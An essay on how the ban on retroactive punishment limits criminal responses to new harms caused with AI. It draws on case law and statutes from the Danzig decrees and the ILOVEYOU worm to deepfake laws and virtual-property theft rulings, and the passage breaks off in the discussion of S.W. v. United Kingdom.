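# How the ban on retroactive law constrains responses to new harms caused by AI

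## What does the ban on retroactive punishment forbid?

Most legal systems forbid the state from punishing people for acts that were not crimes at the time. Lawyers call this the legality principle, and it also requires that the law was clear enough when the person acted. Its older Latin name is *nullum crimen, nulla poena sine lege*, meaning "no crime and no punishment without law."

Suppose a company runs an AI service that seriously harms thousands of people in March, and no existing offence covers what the company did. In June, Parliament makes that conduct a crime. Prosecutors can use the new statute against what the company does from then on, but not against what it did in March, no matter how bad the harm was or how clearly legislators had the company in mind. Applying the statute to the March conduct would make it a retroactive law, meaning a law that changes the legal consequences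 of acts done before it took effect. The result is a legality gap, in which a harmful act goes unpunished because no offence covered it at the time.

The company may still have to pay, because the ban concerns punishment and legal systems can also respond to harm in other ways. A *crime* is a wrong that the state prosecutes and punishes with prison or a criminal fine, and a conviction carries public blame. Most crimes also require a state of mind such as intent or recklessness. A *tort* is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue, usually for compensation. An *administrative fine* is a penalty that a regulator, rather than a criminal court, imposes for breaching a legal duty.

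In Europe, at least, a legislature cannot avoid the ban by giving an offence a milder label. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), a digest of case law by the court's registry, lists three criteria for what counts as a criminal offence: how national law classifies it, what kind of offence it is, and how severe a penalty the person risks. The kind of offence matters most. Under these criteria, the court has treated breaches of military discipline and a student's disciplinary offence at a university as outside Article 7. Companies can also rely on the article. In *G.I.E.M. v. Italy* (2018), the court found a breach because Italy had confiscated illegally developed land from companies that it had never prosecuted. Article 7 applies only to a finding of guilt, so an investigation into the March harm, or even a pending prosecution,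 would not by itself violate it.

### Four demands

Continental lawyers divide the legality principle into four requirements. A criminal law must predate the act it punishes, it must be written and clear, and courts must not extend it by analogy.

The ban requires a law that was in force before the act, and the June statute was not. The same requirement rules out a heavier sentence introduced after the act. If fraud carried a maximum sentence of five years in March and Parliament raises it to ten in June, someone who committed fraud in March still faces at most five.

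Countries differ most on the demand for written law. Germany's Basic Law permits punishment only where a law had defined the offence beforehand. German lawyers trace this rule to the Bavarian criminal code of 1813 and take "law" to exclude custom. In common-law countries, judges shaped many crimes case by case, and England still has no statutory definition of murder. The European Convention on Human Rights accommodates both traditions. The European Court of Human Rights reads "law" in Article 7 to include case law, and does not require a state to put an offence into a statute. Common-law countries still require that the crime already exist in some form that people can find.

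Clarity is a matter of degree. The Greek constitution requires that a criminal law define the elements of the act, but no legislature can describe every case in advance, and the European test requires only that a person could have foreseen liability, with legal advice if necessary. The demand for clarity pushes criminal law towards *rules*, which are legal commands, such as a speed limit, whose content lawmakers fix before people act. But lawmakers who cannot predict what AI systems will be able to do in two years have good reason to prefer *standards*, which are commands, such as "take reasonable care", whose content a court or regulator settles after people act. Much of the difficulty with AI comes from this conflict.

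The ban on analogy limits courts rather than legislatures. A judge may interpret the words of an offence but may not punish conduct outside them on the ground that it is as bad as the conduct they cover. In *Başkaya and Okçuoğlu v. Turkey* (1999), the Turkish courts had sent a publisher to prison under a provision that applied to editors-in-chief. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation, even though the two jobs are similar.

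### The analogy clause of 1935

Nazi law is the standard example of the danger of punishing people by analogy. On 28 June 1935 Hitler's government amended German criminal law to let courts punish acts that no statute covered. Two months later Danzig, a free city with a Nazi government and a constitution guaranteed by the League of Nations, adopted nearly the same text.

Danzig's penal code had until then allowed a penalty only if a law in force before the act prescribed it. The new version also allowed punishment for an act that deserved it according to the basic idea of a penal law and "sound popular feeling". The prosecutor, and later the trial court, first asked whether popular feeling condemned the act. If it did and no statute applied, they looked for a statute whose underlying idea fitted, and the court sentenced the defendant under the closest one. A companion ordinance required courts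 to send the government's justice department two copies of every such judgment. They had to do the same when they refused such a conviction against the prosecutor's wishes, so the government would know which judges were reluctant.

Opposition parties in Danzig petitioned the League, whose Council asked the Permanent Court of International Justice (1935) for an opinion. Danzig's representative argued that "real justice" would now replace "formal justice", and offered a new maxim, no crime without punishment. By nine votes to three, the judges advised that the decrees violated the city's constitution. Their main reason was that judges differ in what they believe to be the idea behind a statute or what they believe the public condemns, and a defendant cannot look up those beliefs beforehand. Under such a system the criminal character of an act "will be known to the judge alone". The judges conceded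 that ordinary criminal statutes also use general definitions and leave courts some discretion, and that the limit of this discretion may be hard to locate. They thought Danzig had gone so far past the limit that they did not need to say where it was.

After the war, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Nazi judges and justice officials and considered the original German law allowing punishment by analogy. In its view, the law subjected citizens to a judge's arbitrary opinion and created "an atmosphere of terrorism". German courts had also applied it in occupied countries, where people could not have known which acts would count as offences.

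The Danzig decrees had an ordinary-sounding purpose, to let judges fill gaps in the penal law. The episode is still relevant because people want the same thing when a new technology hurts someone and no offence fits. But lawyers sometimes overstate what it settles. The decrees freed judges from the statutory text altogether, so their failure is poor evidence about whether a judge may read the existing words of a fraud statute generously.

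### The constitutional and treaty texts

The United States Constitution contains the ban twice. Article I forbids Congress to pass any ex post facto law in section 9 and forbids the states to do so in section 10. Taken literally, the phrase would cover any law about past events. Its narrower meaning in American law, a retroactive law that creates or increases punishment, comes from Justice Samuel Chase, in *Calder v. Bull*, a Supreme Court case of 1798 about an inheritance. A Connecticut probate court had rejected a will, the state legislature ordered a new hearing, and the second hearing went the other way. The relatives who lost the property called the legislature's order an ex post facto law. Chase answered that the clause protects people from punishment and was never meant to secure property or contracts. He counted four kinds of law as ex post facto:

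1. a law that makes an act criminal although it was innocent when done, and punishes it;
2. a law that makes a crime more serious than it was at the time;
3. a law that attaches a greater punishment to a crime already committed;
4. a law that changes the rules of evidence so that the state can convict on less testimony, or different testimony, than it needed at the time of the offence.

American courts still use this list. Applying the June statute to conduct in March would fall into the first category. An AI case could also fall into the evidence category, for instance if a legislature responded to a scandal by letting prosecutors convict on proof that the law did not accept when the harm occurred. The list does not cover a retroactive law that really is about compensation rather than punishment.

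Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights bars a conviction for any act or omission that was not an offence under national or international law when the person committed it, and it bars a heavier penalty than the one that applied then. States may suspend some Convention rights in war or public emergency, but not this one, so a government could not set it aside by declaring an AI disaster an emergency.

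The United Nations adopted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1966, and it took effect in 1976. Its Article 15 contains the same ban and adds the more lenient law rule, under which a defendant benefits from a milder criminal law passed after the offence. Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights contains both rules and also requires that penalties not be disproportionate to the offence. According to the official explanation in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 49*, the Charter's drafters took the more lenient law rule from the practice of several member states and from the Covenant.

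The European Convention does not say that defendants should benefit from a later, milder law, but the Strasbourg court read that rule into Article 7 in *Scoppola v. Italy* (2009) and told Italy to replace a life sentence with one of no more than thirty years. Chase's reading of the Ex Post Facto Clause allows a legislature to soften the criminal law for past acts but does not require it to. The difference could matter for AI statutes, which legislatures are likely to revise often, because a European defendant who broke a strict early version could claim the benefit of a looser later one. The court limited the rule in *Mørck Jensen v. Denmark* (2022), holding that a man who entered a conflict zone while Denmark banned entry could not rely on the ban's later repeal. Denmark had lifted the ban because conditions in the zone had changed, and the repeal had nothing to do with whether such conduct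 was blameworthy.

### The exception after 1945

The second paragraph of Article 7 permits trying and punishing a person for an act that, when committed, was criminal under "the general principles of law recognised by civilised nations". The EU Charter has the same exception without the word "civilised". According to the Charter's official explanation, the exception mainly concerns crimes against humanity.

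The exception goes back to the trials of Nazi leaders. At the main Nuremberg trial, the defendants invoked the legality principle. They argued that before they waged aggressive war, no state had made it a crime, no statute had set a penalty for it, and no court had existed to try it. The tribunal replied that the principle was one of justice and did not limit sovereignty, and that justice did not require letting off men who had attacked neighbouring states in defiance of treaties. The American tribunal that tried the Nazi judges agreed. It added, in the text of its judgment at the Mazal Library, that international law develops through judicial decisions, and that applying the ex post facto ban to those decisions would "strangle that law at birth".

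This reasoning is in some tension with the same tribunal's condemnation of punishment by analogy. In *Nuremberg, Tokyo, and Other Postwar Cases*, the legal scholar Kenneth Gallant (2009) defends the Nuremberg ruling on the narrower ground that it correctly stated the law of its time, when legality was not yet a human right that an individual could assert against a state under international law. That defence is persuasive as history, but a government today could not use it, because Article 7 now gives individuals that right.

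The Convention's drafters added the second paragraph to remove any doubt about the prosecutions that followed the Second World War. The European Court of Human Rights has read it only as a clarification for that purpose and has refused to treat it as a general exception. Bosnia relied on it to defend heavier sentences for war crimes committed in 1992 and 1993, and lost. Lithuania relied on it to defend a man's conviction for genocide, under a 2003 code, for acts against members of a political group in 1953. The court found a violation because international law in 1953 did not count political groups among the possible victims of genocide.

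When late prosecutions have survived, it has usually been because a law against the act already existed. After reunification, German courts applied East Germany's own statutes to convict East German leaders and a border guard over the killing of people who had tried to cross the border. The Strasbourg court accepted the convictions because the practice of shooting fugitives had flagrantly breached those statutes and could not count as law. This reasoning would not help a prosecutor with the March harm unless someone had used the AI service for an act that was already a crime under international law, such as a war crime.

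### The reasons for the ban, and the wrongdoer who knew

The oldest argument for the ban is that people need notice of what the law forbids. Justice Clarence Thomas collected several versions of this argument in a concurring opinion in *Ellingburg v. United States* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case on whether restitution to crime victims counts as punishment. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, held that nobody can foresee that a lawful act will later become unlawful, so punishing a person for not avoiding it is cruel and unjust. He thought retroactive laws were worse than the emperor Caligula's practice of writing laws in tiny letters and hanging them on high pillars. James Iredell, defending the new American constitution, wanted people to know that what they did innocently today could not be "tortured into guilt and danger to-morrow".

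Chase put more weight on arbitrary power. He had in mind acts of the British Parliament that condemned particular people. Some declared conduct to be treason after the event. Others accepted one witness where the law required two, or raised the penalty. Parliament always justified these acts by the safety of the kingdom, but Chase believed that ambition or personal malice had motivated nearly all of their supporters. Legislators who write a law about past conduct already know whom it will affect, whereas a law about future conduct binds anyone who breaks it, including the legislators and their friends.

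Another argument is that legislatures should create crimes rather than judges, because a legislature decides in public and in general terms, while a judge decides with one defendant in view. The Permanent Court of International Justice relied on this point when it objected that the Danzig decrees gave judges a function the constitution had reserved to the law.

Now suppose that internal messages show the company knew in March that its service would injure people. This weakens the argument from notice, but only partly, because knowing that an act is harmful is different from knowing that it is a crime. Plenty of harmful conduct is lawful, from selling cigarettes to driving a rival out of business. The American tribunal at Nuremberg based its test on knowledge of the law. In a passage of its judgment available from the Mazal Library, it denied the ban's protection to a defendant who knew that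 the act was already a punishable crime in his own country. One can reply that people who knowingly hurt others take the risk that a later law will punish them. This reply is strong for mass murder, which nobody could have believed was permitted, but much weaker for a new AI product, where informed people may have disagreed in good faith about what the company owed its users.

The argument from arbitrary power applies whatever the company knew. Parliament's targets were also people the majority considered wicked, and some no doubt were. If bad motives were enough to lift the ban, legislators angry about a scandal would decide whether the motives were bad enough.

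The argument about who may create crimes protects the company in April, when there is no statute yet and a prosecutor asks a judge to treat the March harm as close enough to some older offence. It gives the company no protection against the June statute, because a legislature passed it.

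## When has a new technology caused harm that no crime covered?

Prosecutors have faced the problem in the imaginary March example with real technologies too. The best-documented case involved a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. The worm spread from the Philippines in May 2000, when the country had no law against computer crime.

### The ILOVEYOU worm

On 4 May 2000, people in Hong Kong received emails with the subject "I LOVE YOU" and an attachment that looked like a love letter. Opening it started a program that damaged files on the computer and sent the same email to every contact in its address book. The worm then spread to Europe and the United States, according to *Country Report on Cybercrime* by the Philippine police officer Gilbert Sosa. Nextgov's *Love bug charges dropped* reports that it went to about 84 million users and affected 2.5 to 3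 million of them. Sosa gives a damage estimate of $5.5 billion and mentions reports of $10 billion. These totals work out to between $1,800 and $4,000 per affected user, and Sosa does not explain how they were calculated, so they are best treated as rough guesses.

Internet providers traced the worm to a telephone line in the apartment of Onel de Guzman, a former computer student. His college had rejected his thesis proposal for a program that steals internet passwords, and his professors noticed similarities between the proposal and the worm. National Bureau of Investigation agents raided the apartment on 8 May. They took 17 diskettes, telephones and computer accessories, but found no computer or modem, according to CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook*. De Guzman acknowledged that he might have released the worm by accident and refused to say whether he had written it.

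The Bureau then spent more than a month looking for a law to charge him under. The closest was the Access Devices Regulation Act of 1998, which covered the use of credit cards, account numbers and passwords to obtain money, goods or services. The mention of passwords gave it some connection to computers, but the government's lawyers thought the connection too weak. In a memorandum quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, Chief State Counsel Elmer Bautista told the justice secretary that nothing in the Act dealt with hacking or its effects. He added that a hacker's intention is "not to defraud but to destroy files".

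On 29 June investigators charged de Guzman with theft and with violating the 1998 Act, and he faced up to twenty years in prison. In August the Department of Justice dismissed all the charges. It ruled that the Act did not apply to hacking and that investigators had not presented enough evidence of theft.

By then the Philippines had a suitable law. President Joseph Estrada had signed the Electronic Commerce Act on 14 June, two weeks before the charges. It punishes hacking and introducing viruses with six months to three years in prison and a fine of at least 100,000 pesos, which can rise to match the damage. Prosecutors could not use it against de Guzman because the worm had spread six weeks before the signing.

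The department dismissed the case on two grounds, though Sosa and many retellings give only the lack of a law as the reason. Even if the new Act had been in force in May, prosecutors would have had to prove, without a computer as evidence, that de Guzman had released the worm and had not done so by accident. The missing offence was enough to end the case, but he might have avoided prison even if the Act had applied.

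The United States and Britain already had laws against computer crime, so a legislature could have foreseen the kind of harm the worm caused. Pinsent Masons thought it was still possible for the Philippines to extradite a suspect to one of those countries. But extradition treaties usually require the act to be a crime in both countries, so the gap in Philippine law was also an obstacle to extradition.

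The first hacking conviction under the new Act came in September 2005, when a man pleaded guilty to attacking government websites. He was sentenced to one to two years in prison but applied for probation and got it. Some years later, Sosa was still urging Congress to pass a broader statute, because the Act punished hacking, viruses and copyright violations but not other computer crimes such as online fraud.

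### Photographs on a Boston trolley

The Philippines had no computer crime statute, while Massachusetts had a statute on secret photography whose wording did not cover what a man did with a phone camera.

In 2010, transit police in Boston arrested Michael Robertson for trying to photograph up women's skirts on a trolley. State law made it a crime to secretly photograph a person who was "nude or partially nude" and who reasonably expected not to be photographed in that way. Prosecutors argued that the law protected a woman if a camera could photograph beneath her clothing. The state's highest court disagreed in *Commonwealth v. Robertson*, decided on 5 March 2014. It held that a person is partially nude only if some private part of the body is exposed to view, and the women on the trolley were fully dressed. The judges accepted that a passenger can reasonably expect strangers not to photograph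 up her skirt, but concluded that the statute as written did not protect that expectation.

The Massachusetts legislature passed an amendment the day after the ruling, and the governor signed it the following day. The amendment made it a crime to secretly photograph the sexual or intimate parts of a person under or around the clothing. It came more than three years after the arrest and could not apply to Robertson.

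The drafters of the old offence had in mind someone spying on people who were undressed. A small camera let someone intrude in much the same way on people who were clothed. Gaps of this kind are more relevant to AI than the Philippine one, because nearly all countries now have laws on fraud, harassment, computer damage or sexual images. The wording of those laws may not fit a new way of doing the same harm.

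### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is an image, recording or video generated or altered with AI that people would take for genuine. A 2015 statute in England and Wales left a gap for sexual deepfakes of adults. It made it a crime to disclose a private sexual photograph without the person's consent and with intent to cause distress, but it excluded pictures that were sexual only because someone had altered or combined them. A man who put his former partner's face on a pornographic actor's body and posted the picture therefore did not commit this offence, even if he meant to distress her. Prosecutors could charge harassment or malicious communications in some of these cases, but those offences had their own requirements, and sharing a single image among friends might meet none of them.

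The Online Safety Act 2023 created a broader offence of sharing intimate images, which has been in force since January 2024 and covers images that appear to show the person. The offence did not cover people who made such images without sharing them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. That offence took effect in February 2026.

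English law on images of children did not have the same gap. Since 1994 it has covered any "pseudo-photograph", meaning an image, made by computer or otherwise, that appears to be a photograph. The same software can produce both kinds of image, so the difference came from the drafting. Legislators in 2015 defined the image by how it was made instead of by how it looked, as the 1994 law had done.

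A Long Island man posted sexual deepfakes of more than a dozen women, using photographs of them from their school years. The Nassau County District Attorney, Anne Donnelly, said in 2023 that New York lacked adequate criminal statutes for deepfake pornography. He still received six months in jail because he had pleaded guilty to other offences, including stalking. Later that year, New York extended its offence of sharing intimate images to digitally altered ones.

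Elsewhere in Europe, the problem has been uncertainty about what the law covers. Peralta Gutiérrez (2026), in *Discussion Paper on Deepfakes and Criminal Law*, describes two cases for a working group of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which nearly all European states belong. In Almendralejo, Spain, minors used an app to "undress" photographs of girls from social media and shared the results in messaging groups. The case ended in convictions, but it raised doubts about whether a synthetic nude meets existing definitions of pornography. In Denmark, police identified a man who sold subscriptions to AI-generated child abuse images and possessed tens of thousands of such images. His case raised the question of whether the law covers images of children who do not exist, since the definition in some countries assumes a real child. The paper reports legal doubt, which is weaker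 evidence of a gap in the law than a court ruling like *Robertson*.

Many legislatures have responded with new offences. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person online without consent, expressly including computer-generated images. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the person shown is an adult and three if a minor. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. South Korea punishes possession of sexually explicit deepfakes as well as publication. In October 2026 an Australian court sentenced the first person under that country's federal deepfake laws, for making and distributing explicit images of a teenage girl. He avoided jail after the judge found "no malicious motive", according to International Business Times UK's *Australian Man Who Made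 Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026).

Some new statutes cover more than sexual images. In 2024 Latvia made it a crime to use deepfakes to influence elections. Skaramuca notes in *Criminal Liability for Harm Caused by Artificial Intelligence Systems* that Croatia introduced an offence in 2025 for harm that AI systems cause.

Not all of these statutes show that a gap had existed. Peru has made the use of AI an aggravating factor in certain offences, and an aggravating factor applies only to acts that are already crimes. Legislators also pass specific laws to raise penalties, settle a doubt about the law, place duties on platforms or show voters that they have acted.

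### When an offence exists and nobody is punished

An AI harm can go unpunished even when a statute plainly covers the conduct. A constitutional right may prevent the state from enforcing the offence, there may be no human who had the required state of mind, or prosecutors may be unable to prove what happened. Newspapers and politicians often describe all three problems as gaps in the law, but a legality gap exists only when no offence covers the conduct.

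*United States v. Anderegg*, which the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit decided on 25 August 2026, is an example of a constitutional right affecting a prosecution (full opinion in Law.co, *United States v. Steven Anderegg*, 2026). According to the government, Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. Prosecutors accepted that none of the images depicted a real child. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images and with transferring them to a minor.

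Congress had covered this conduct in 2003, long before such software existed. The statute applies to obscene images of minors "of any kind", including computer-generated ones, and states that the child need not exist. In American law, "obscene" means sexual material that is patently offensive by community standards and has no serious value. Anderegg objected only to the possession charge, citing the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

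Three Supreme Court decisions determined the outcome. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to punish people for having sexual images of real children at home, because the state's purpose was to protect the victims and destroy the market for exploiting them. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a ban on images that only appeared to show children, because nobody had abused a child to make them.

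Anderegg's images were obscene, he had them at home, and they involved no real child, so the appeals court started from *Stanley*. The government then had to show a reason as strong as the one in *Osborne*. It argued that offenders could use such images to groom children, that the images might make abuse seem normal, that a ban would shrink the market for real images, and that investigators can no longer tell real images from generated ones. The judges found that the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002. That decision had left room for stronger evidence of a link between virtual images and abuse, but the government mostly repeated its old brief, and the judges found the research inconclusive when they read it themselves.

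The judges therefore upheld the dismissal of the possession charge, but admitted to "some misgivings" about applying a precedent from 2002 to present technology. Two of the three added that they would welcome new guidance from the Supreme Court. In *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), the child-protection group PACT urges the Supreme Court to revisit what the group calls "dial-up-era jurisprudence". Anderegg still faces charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images, so he could still go to prison for most of what prosecutors say he did.

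When no crime covers a harmful act, a legislature can outlaw it for the future, as Massachusetts did in two days. Congress cannot do the same here, because another statute against home possession would conflict with the same precedents. Prosecutors would need better evidence of harm to real children, or the Supreme Court would have to change its mind.

Harm can also go unpunished because no human intended it. In 2015, Amsterdam police questioned a software developer whose Twitter bot, which assembled posts at random from his earlier ones, had produced what looked like a death threat. He took the bot down at their request. Threatening people was already a crime, but nobody had intended a threat, which left a culpability gap. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of National Responses to the CDPC-AICL Questionnaire on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Belgium predicted that most intentional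 offences involving AI systems would go unpunished unless someone had used or programmed the system for that purpose. Belgium based this prediction on legal scholarship, however, and knew of no Belgian case or investigation involving a crime committed by AI.

Failures of proof are the hardest to identify from outside, as a recent acquittal in New Hampshire shows. The state's offence of fraudulent use of deepfakes took effect on 1 January 2025. Six weeks later Jaxen Cole, a motorcycle stunt rider with a large online following, posted a video from inside a police station with a caption in which he asked an officer to be his valentine. The Laconia Daily Sun (2025) reported the allegation that Cole had taken footage from the officer's body camera and altered the voice so that the officer seemed to praise his riding. Prosecutors charged him with two felonies. A jury found him not guilty in September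 2026, as Martin reported in *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*.

The charge against Cole did not require proof that the video was AI-generated, although the verdict may still show how hard such proof has become, as Sandle (2026) suggests in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes*, it was enough that someone had digitally altered the officer's face, body or voice, and the prosecutors alleged that the video differed from the authentic recording. They also had to prove that Cole knew what he was doing and acted to embarrass, harass or otherwise harm the officer, and the statute exempts satire and parody. A jury could have accepted that the voice was fake and still have thought the video was a joke. Another New Hampshire jury acquitted a political consultant in 2025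 although he admitted arranging AI-generated robocalls that imitated President Biden, as Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*.

Whatever persuaded Cole's jury, the ban on retroactive punishment did not protect him, because the offence was in force when he posted the video.

### How often it happens

Nobody appears to have counted legality gaps involving AI. The nearest thing to a count is the Council of Europe's 2025 survey, to which 24 states replied. Half of them reported court cases or criminal investigations in which someone had used AI to commit or facilitate a crime, according to Peralta Gutiérrez. Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material made up 77 per cent of the reported offences. These figures are weak evidence about gaps, because a case normally enters such a count when police or prosecutors think that an existing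 law applies.

The written answers are more useful, although they are governments' descriptions of their own law. Belgium has no AI-specific offence but listed many ordinary offences that could cover deepfakes, including voyeurism, sharing sexual images without consent, defamation, fraud and forgery. It saw no need for a special offence against AI systems built for malicious purposes. Bosnia and Herzegovina called its legislation outdated for new forms of digital crime, yet its criminal codes already punish computer fraud and unauthorised access. The code of its Brčko District also punishes anyone who damages or deletes another person's data, so a prosecutor there could have charged the author of the ILOVEYOU worm.

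In January 2026 the working group asked its members how far existing international instruments address crimes involving deepfakes, and sixteen states answered:

| Answer | States |
|---|---|
| To a large extent | 1 |
| To some extent | 8 |
| To a limited extent | 5 |
| Not at all | 2 |

Because the question was about treaties, a state could answer "not at all" even if its own criminal code covered every harmful deepfake. The Netherlands explained that its offences are technology-neutral, so whether an image is illegal does not depend on how it was made. Norway had not identified an urgent need for a new instrument, and the United Kingdom saw no need for one. However, twelve of the sixteen wanted any new instrument to cover sexual deepfakes made or shared without consent, and twelve wanted it to cover abuse images of simulated children. Peralta Gutiérrez concludes that existing offences may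 apply in many instances, but lists synthetic minors and large-scale automated distribution among the points of uncertainty.

This evidence suggests that new technologies rarely cause harm that no existing crime covers, and that the gaps for AI have mostly involved sexual images, where older statutes assumed a real photograph or a real child. Existing fraud laws, by contrast, still cover fraud committed with a cloned voice. Even where there was a gap, prosecutors in several of the best-known cases charged another offence, as they did on Long Island, so the defendant was still punished, but less severely or under a different label.

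The true number could still be much higher. *Robertson* is on record because prosecutors pursued a doubtful charge to the state's highest court. When a police officer tells a victim that no crime has occurred, there is no judgment and usually no statistic. A proper count would need records of the complaints that police and prosecutors dropped because no offence fitted, and the Council of Europe did not ask for them.

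## How far may judges stretch an old crime to fit a new harm?

The Massachusetts court refused to hold that a clothed woman is "partially nude" when a camera points up her skirt, a reading that would have allowed Michael Robertson's conviction. Other courts have accepted similar arguments, applying old statutes to new technologies without any action by the legislature. The legality principle allows judges to interpret a statute but forbids them to extend it by analogy, and it is hard to tell the two apart.

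Suppose an old statute punishes anyone who secretly opens another person's letter, and a man reads his neighbour's email. A judge who asks whether an email is a "letter" is interpreting the statute, while one who concedes that it is not, but convicts because reading email is just as intrusive, is reasoning by analogy. A judge who wants to convict will rarely concede this, because it is easy to say that "letter" means any private written message and call that interpretation.

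The ban therefore needs some limit on how broadly courts can read the words of a criminal law. German courts will not go beyond the widest meaning that a member of the public could give the words. In 1995 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied this limit to protesters who had blocked a road by sitting on it. Lower courts had convicted them of coercion by "violence", reasoning that the sight of them put psychological pressure on drivers to stop. The constitutional court held that the protesters could not have foreseen that sitting in a road would count as violence.

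Even better-drafted laws would need interpretation. Allen (1987), in *The Erosion of Legality in American Criminal Justice*, uses the example of murder, which for centuries meant killing a person with malice. Once machines could keep a victim's heart beating after the brain had died, courts had to decide whether the attacker had yet "killed" the victim, a question nobody could have asked when the definition was written. Allen also points out that courts usually settle a disputed meaning after the defendant has acted. Some retroactivity is therefore part of ordinary judging, and the difficulty is deciding how much to tolerate.

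### Stolen electricity

In the 1890s German prosecutors charged people who had tapped electricity with theft, which the criminal code defined as taking a movable "thing" that belonged to someone else. The Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court, held in 1896 and again in 1899 that electricity was not a thing, because it was not a physical object. The legislature then made tapping electricity a separate offence. The parliamentary index in BSB München's *Elektrizität* dates the first debate to 27 February 1900 and the Act to 9 April, about six weeks later. But more than three years had passed since the first ruling, and prosecutors could not use the new offence against anyone who had tapped a cable in that time.

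German law students still learn the ban on analogy from this episode, according to Brodowski (2010) in *Strafbare Entziehung elektrischer Energie durch Aufladen eines Mobiltelefons?*, an article on whether charging a mobile phone can be a crime. Some German writers now argue that the special offence was unnecessary because electrons are matter, so a court could have called them things. Brodowski finds this far-fetched as physics, because the electrons largely shift back and forth in the wire and the customer uses up only the energy.

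The special offence also needed interpreting. In 2009 a German employer dismissed a worker and accused them of a crime for charging a phone at work with electricity worth €0.00014. Brodowski argues that the offence does not apply if the employer provides the socket for general use, but many commentators would ask whether the employer had forbidden that device.

The Dutch Supreme Court reached the opposite result on 23 May 1921. A dentist had stopped his electricity meter at certain times to use power without paying. Dutch law defined theft as taking a "good" that belonged to someone else, and the court held that electricity was a good because people can control it (Dommering, 2013, *De door het recht bestuurde wereld is altijd virtueel geweest*). The first article of the Dutch criminal code contained the legality principle, so the two courts worked under much the same constraint. The German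 judges asked what kind of object a thing is, while the Dutch judges gave more weight to the purpose of theft law, which is to protect what people own. The Dutch word may also be a little wider than the German one, so the comparison is imperfect.

Germany's approach left dishonest people unpunished for several years. The Dutch court punished the dentist straight away, but its ruling made it harder to say what counted as a "good".

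### From electricity to virtual gold

In 1982 the Dutch Supreme Court held that a person could embezzle money in a bank account, because such money has the same function in society as cash. In 1995 it held that a PIN code was not a good, since it was a combination of numbers stored in someone's mind. A year later it held that computer data were not a good either, in a case about an employee who had taken company diskettes home and copied the data. The court reasoned that a person who controls a good necessarily loses that control when someone else takes it, whereas the company still had its data.

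The next test involved RuneScape, an online game in which players collect virtual objects. In September 2007 two boys stopped a 13-year-old on his way home and demanded his. When he refused, they took him to a house, kicked him, threatened him with knives and forced him to log in. They then moved an amulet and a mask from his account to one of theirs. The defence lawyer argued that the objects were neither tangible nor material and, unlike electricity, had no economic value, according to Claims Journal's *Online Game Theft Earns Real-World Conviction* (2012).

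The Supreme Court upheld the theft conviction in January 2012, and the boy had to do 144 hours of community service. The judges reasoned that the objects had real value to the players, who spent time and effort obtaining them. The victim also lost exclusive control of them within the game, which distinguished the amulet from the copied diskettes. The defence argued that the objects were computer data, which the court's own case law excluded from theft. The court answered that something can have features of both data and goods, and that in borderline cases the classification depends heavily on the circumstances and on how the judge assesses them.

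That last statement is hard to reconcile with fair notice, because a person cannot look up a judge's assessment in advance. The Dutch scholar Bert-Jaap Koops criticised the ruling for leaving the boundary between data and goods unclear, and Dommering agrees that the distinction has damaged legal certainty. Dommering traces the trouble to 1921, because he thinks the dentist prevented the company from measuring the energy he used, rather than really taking energy from anyone. The article *Dutch Supreme Court 2012* raises another difficulty, which is that the game's producer owns the virtual objects and loses nothing when they move between players.

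These are good objections to the reasoning, but the boy had a weak claim to sympathy for lack of warning. Beating and threatening someone were already crimes, so he knew he was committing an offence. The dispute was about whether he had also committed theft.

An English case involved the same game. Prosecutors allege that Andrew Lakeman, a developer at the company that publishes it, broke into 68 players' accounts in 2018, took about 705 billion gold pieces and sold them for £543,123. The trial judge ruled that gold pieces were not property and that nobody could steal them, partly because the game could produce an infinite supply. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *R v Andrew Lakeman* (2026). The judges observed that a factory can also produce paper clips without limit, yet each paper clip is still property. They held that the Theft Act 1968 covers anything people would normally describe as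 capable of being stolen, unless there is a good reason for an exception. Knowledge is one exception, because a person who learns a secret does not deprive the owner of it. An earlier court had therefore acquitted a student who took an exam paper, read it and put it back.

The judges wrote that if theft law had a gap, a court should not fill it. But they also thought it would be "surprising and unsatisfactory" if Lakeman's alleged conduct were not theft, the sort of reaction that tempts judges to fill gaps. Their definition of property is also nearly circular, because theft requires property and they define property as whatever people can steal. Solicitors Journal's *Digital property law risks overreach after 2025 act* uses the case to warn that English law risks stretching the concept of property too far.

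Even so, the English ruling is easier to defend than the Dutch one. Parliament had defined property in 1968 to include "other intangible property", so the court did not have to stretch a word for physical objects to cover something virtual. The UK Supreme Court later refused Lakeman permission to appeal, according to the law firm Wiggin's *From loot to litigation*. However, an English court decided in 1975 that electricity is not property under the 1968 Act, so prosecutors still have to use a separate offence for it.

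### The European test

The European Court of Human Rights set its limit on how far judges may change the criminal law in *S.W. v. United Kingdom* and *C.R. v. United Kingdom*, which it decided together in 1995. For more than two centuries English lawyers had accepted that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, because she was taken to have consented by marrying him. The two applicants attacked their wives in 1989 and 1990. In 1991 the English courts declared that the husband's immunity was no longer law, and the men were convicted, one of rape and the other of attempted rape. Both complained that they had been punished for something that was not a crime when they did it.

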